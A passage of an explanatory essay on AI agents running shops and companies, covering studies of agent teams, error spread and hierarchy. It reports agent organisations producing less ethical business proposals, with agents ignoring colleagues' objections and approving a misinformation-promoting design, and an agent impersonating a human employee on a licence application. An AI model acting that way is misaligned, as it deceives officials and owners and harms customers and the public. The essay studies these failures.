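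Using better models, or more of them, may not solve this either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which models made rough estimates of quantities. Averaging the answers of 15 models would shrink the bias almost fourfold if their errors were unrelated, but on one set of questions averaging did not shrink it at all. The correlations could be higher or lower in running a business than in forecasting or estimation.

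Shared errors could strengthen or weaken control, and a single value of *a* can't describe both effects. Two copies of a model may interpret an instruction the same way, so less of its meaning is lost between them than between two people. But if the agent at the top misunderstands the owner, every copy below it may find the misunderstanding reasonable and fail to correct it.

### When teams of agents do better

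Controlled tests of agent teams show the effect of team structure better than the shops do, although the tasks are much shorter. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every structure had the same tools and task prompts and a matched computing budget, so a team couldn't do better merely by using more computation.

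The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the software joins their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also talk to each other directly.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's score | Relative change with a team |
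|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Tasks of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (centralised) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9.2% (decentralised) |
| WorkBench | Common business activities | 62.9% | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised) to +1.7% (independent) |
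| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) to −2.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) to −39.1% (hybrid) |

Across all of them, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent, but some gains and losses were very large. The financial work is easy to divide. One agent can read the news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent combines what they find. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams still divided the work, with one agent looking up a recipe and another checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

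A large company has both kinds of work. Comparing suppliers in ten countries resembles the financial task, while getting a single order from the warehouse to a customer is more like the Minecraft one. WorkBench is probably the closest of the six to ordinary office work. Using a team made little difference there, except when its members worked separately, and then the results were worse.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to help less once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a benchmark's tasks. This matters because newer models pass that mark on more and more kinds of work. The threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 further cases, but the statistical evidence for the effect was only suggestive once the researchers accounted for having just six benchmarks.

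#### How errors spread

In the experiment, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how much more often teams fail. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent teams, for example, succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time on average and a single agent 46.6 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often.

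Checking the work reduced some mistakes. Single agents left out an earlier fact they needed in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised teams. But the checking used effort that might have gone into the task. A single agent took seven turns per task, a centralised team about 28 and a hybrid team 44. Because the total budget was fixed, each agent in a team had less of it for reasoning, and the centralised team's average success rate (46.3 per cent) was almost the same as the single agent's.

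The experiment tested teams of up to nine agents, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in teams building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents and then rose. Token use measures cost rather than quality, and organising the work better could move the peak. Still, a company with thousands of agents would be far outside the range tested here.

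### Better business, worse conduct

A team of agents can also differ from a single agent in which of the owner's wishes it follows. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), a study mainly by Anthropic researchers, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 12 business tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents. Ten were consulting assignments modelled on cases in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a regional bank wants a larger market share and higher profits, which a real lender allegedly achieved by discriminating against borrowers. The other two tasks were software projects, one to recommend news articles when fake stories attracted the most views, and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

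With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. For the consulting tasks, ethics meant following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. A language model graded the proposals, and the researchers checked its grading by having people rate 74 of them blind. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave the organisations 0.38 for ethics and the single agents 0.72. Single agents refused more assignments, which accounted for about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics scores. The rest of the difference remained when both had completed the assignment.

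The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the assignment into parts, and an agent that had only to produce financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was fair. Some agents did object. Their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them, so the objections never reached the agent that wrote the final proposal. In the news project, one agent designed a way to promote misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved the request anyway. (Cemri and colleagues had found similar failures of checking in programming teams.)

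This complicates Williamson's model, because the same chain can have a high *a* for one intention and a low *a* for another. The business goal passed down these organisations well, while the ethical limits often got lost. Sales targets are short and easy to repeat, but a limit is harder to pass on if the owner never wrote it down or the manager leaves it out of a subtask.

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 mostly closed the gap, except in the news project. The table shows how much higher or lower an organisation scored than a single agent running the same model, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

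| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

The organisations' business advantage largely disappeared along with the ethical gap, so there was less reason to use a team on these tasks. The two GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap in ethics, and organisations running GPT-5-mini did worse at business than a single agent because they had trouble following instructions, such as how to format an email. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) also reports differences between models: the option to delegate makes some less likely to refuse harmful tasks and others more careful. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results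 show that an organisation can behave worse than its members would alone, but not how often this would happen in everyday work.

#### Managers with the power to demand changes

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, isolated one part of hierarchy, the power to send work back. For each of 43 laptops on sale at Amazon, two five-agent teams wrote separate business reports from the specifications and customer reviews. The teams had the same roles, models and tools, but one team's manager could only comment, while the other's could force up to two revisions.

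The manager with more power made the reports slightly worse. They scored an average of 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.72 for the other team's reports, and used 51.5 per cent more tokens. They also contained 53 per cent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The first drafts were about equally good, so the revisions seem to have caused the difference. A likely reason is that an agent told to fix a vague fault hedges its claims instead of improving them.

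The difference is small, and language models judged the reports. Agachan and colleagues argue that authority helps when a manager can verify the work, which would be easier in a shop than with a strategy report, since anyone can check whether a price is below cost. They cite another experiment in which an AI manager improved the performance of human teams. That experiment is some of the better evidence for AI managers because it tested the role itself and had a comparison group.

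### The dispute over companies run by AI

Anthropic made the fairly modest prediction that AI middle managers are plausible. It imagined people taking instructions from an AI about what to order and stock, but said it didn't know whether this would replace existing jobs or create a new kind of business. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the Stockholm café, expressed a similar view, telling AP that workers like him were safe and that "the middle bosses" should worry.

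Petersson goes much further, arguing, according to Lichtenberg, that the danger to existing companies will come from new ones with no humans in them. Asked how far away full replacement is, he said zero years for vending machines, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. He also said that the agents do better in simpler operations, and that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

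That last remark fits the evidence better than his timetable does. He gave the estimate in June 2026, when his own store was losing money and had trouble keeping a staff rota. Two years is a long time at the current pace of progress, so he could still be right, but a profitable vending machine is weak evidence for his estimate.

A stronger argument for his position is that an AI company may not need many layers. A human chain needs regional managers partly because one person can't supervise a thousand shops. A company of agents could copy one successful shopkeeper a thousand times and give every copy the same instructions, so each shop would be only one handover away from the owner and Williamson's losses would hardly accumulate. The risk is that all thousand shops would make the same mistake on the same day. Anthropic warned in 2025 that agents based on similar models could go wrong for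 similar reasons, with cascading effects.

Emrah Karakaya, who teaches industrial economics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, raised a different objection when he asked AP who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. Without the right "organizational infrastructure", he said, an AI's mistakes could harm people, the environment and businesses. However capable an agent is, it has no money of its own to pay compensation and can't lose a licence or go to prison, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does.

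Andon Labs employs the staff at Andon Market and reviewed a dismissal there before it took effect. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg, so an agent-run business can meet at least some legal standards. But Observer reports that Mona, the agent running the café, impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, on the assumption that officials would give priority to a human. In a café with two baristas, the owners can find and correct a false application. A company with thousands of permits and contracts would need a system for finding false applications and someone with the authority to withdraw them.

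Small shops can make agents look worse than they would in large companies, which already have many controls in place. A big retailer typically has stock-tracking software, spending limits for each manager, a legal department, and a rule that the person who orders goods doesn't also approve the payment. An agent working there as one buyer among many would have found it much harder to order 1,000 toilet seat covers or sell tungsten cubes below cost. Some of the failures in these experiments come from running a very small firm, and human owners make the same mistakes.

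But those checks depend on people, or on software that people maintain. A company that kept the checks could probably use agents as middle managers more safely than a start-up could, which supports Anthropic's prediction. The company without humans that Petersson describes would have to use more agents in place of lawyers, auditors and purchasing staff, and these may well make the same errors as the agents they check.

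Petersson suggests that large companies build a "shadow copy", in which an AI makes the company's decisions alongside the people who run it, to see where it fails. This would produce better evidence than another shop, because it would provide the human comparison that the shops lack and test decisions that involve real contracts and many departments. But no supplier would react to the AI's offers and no employee would have to follow its orders, so the test would miss those effects. A company could start with decisions whose results it can check later, such as sales forecasts and stock orders, and have someone outside Andon Labs compare the AI's decisions with the staff's.
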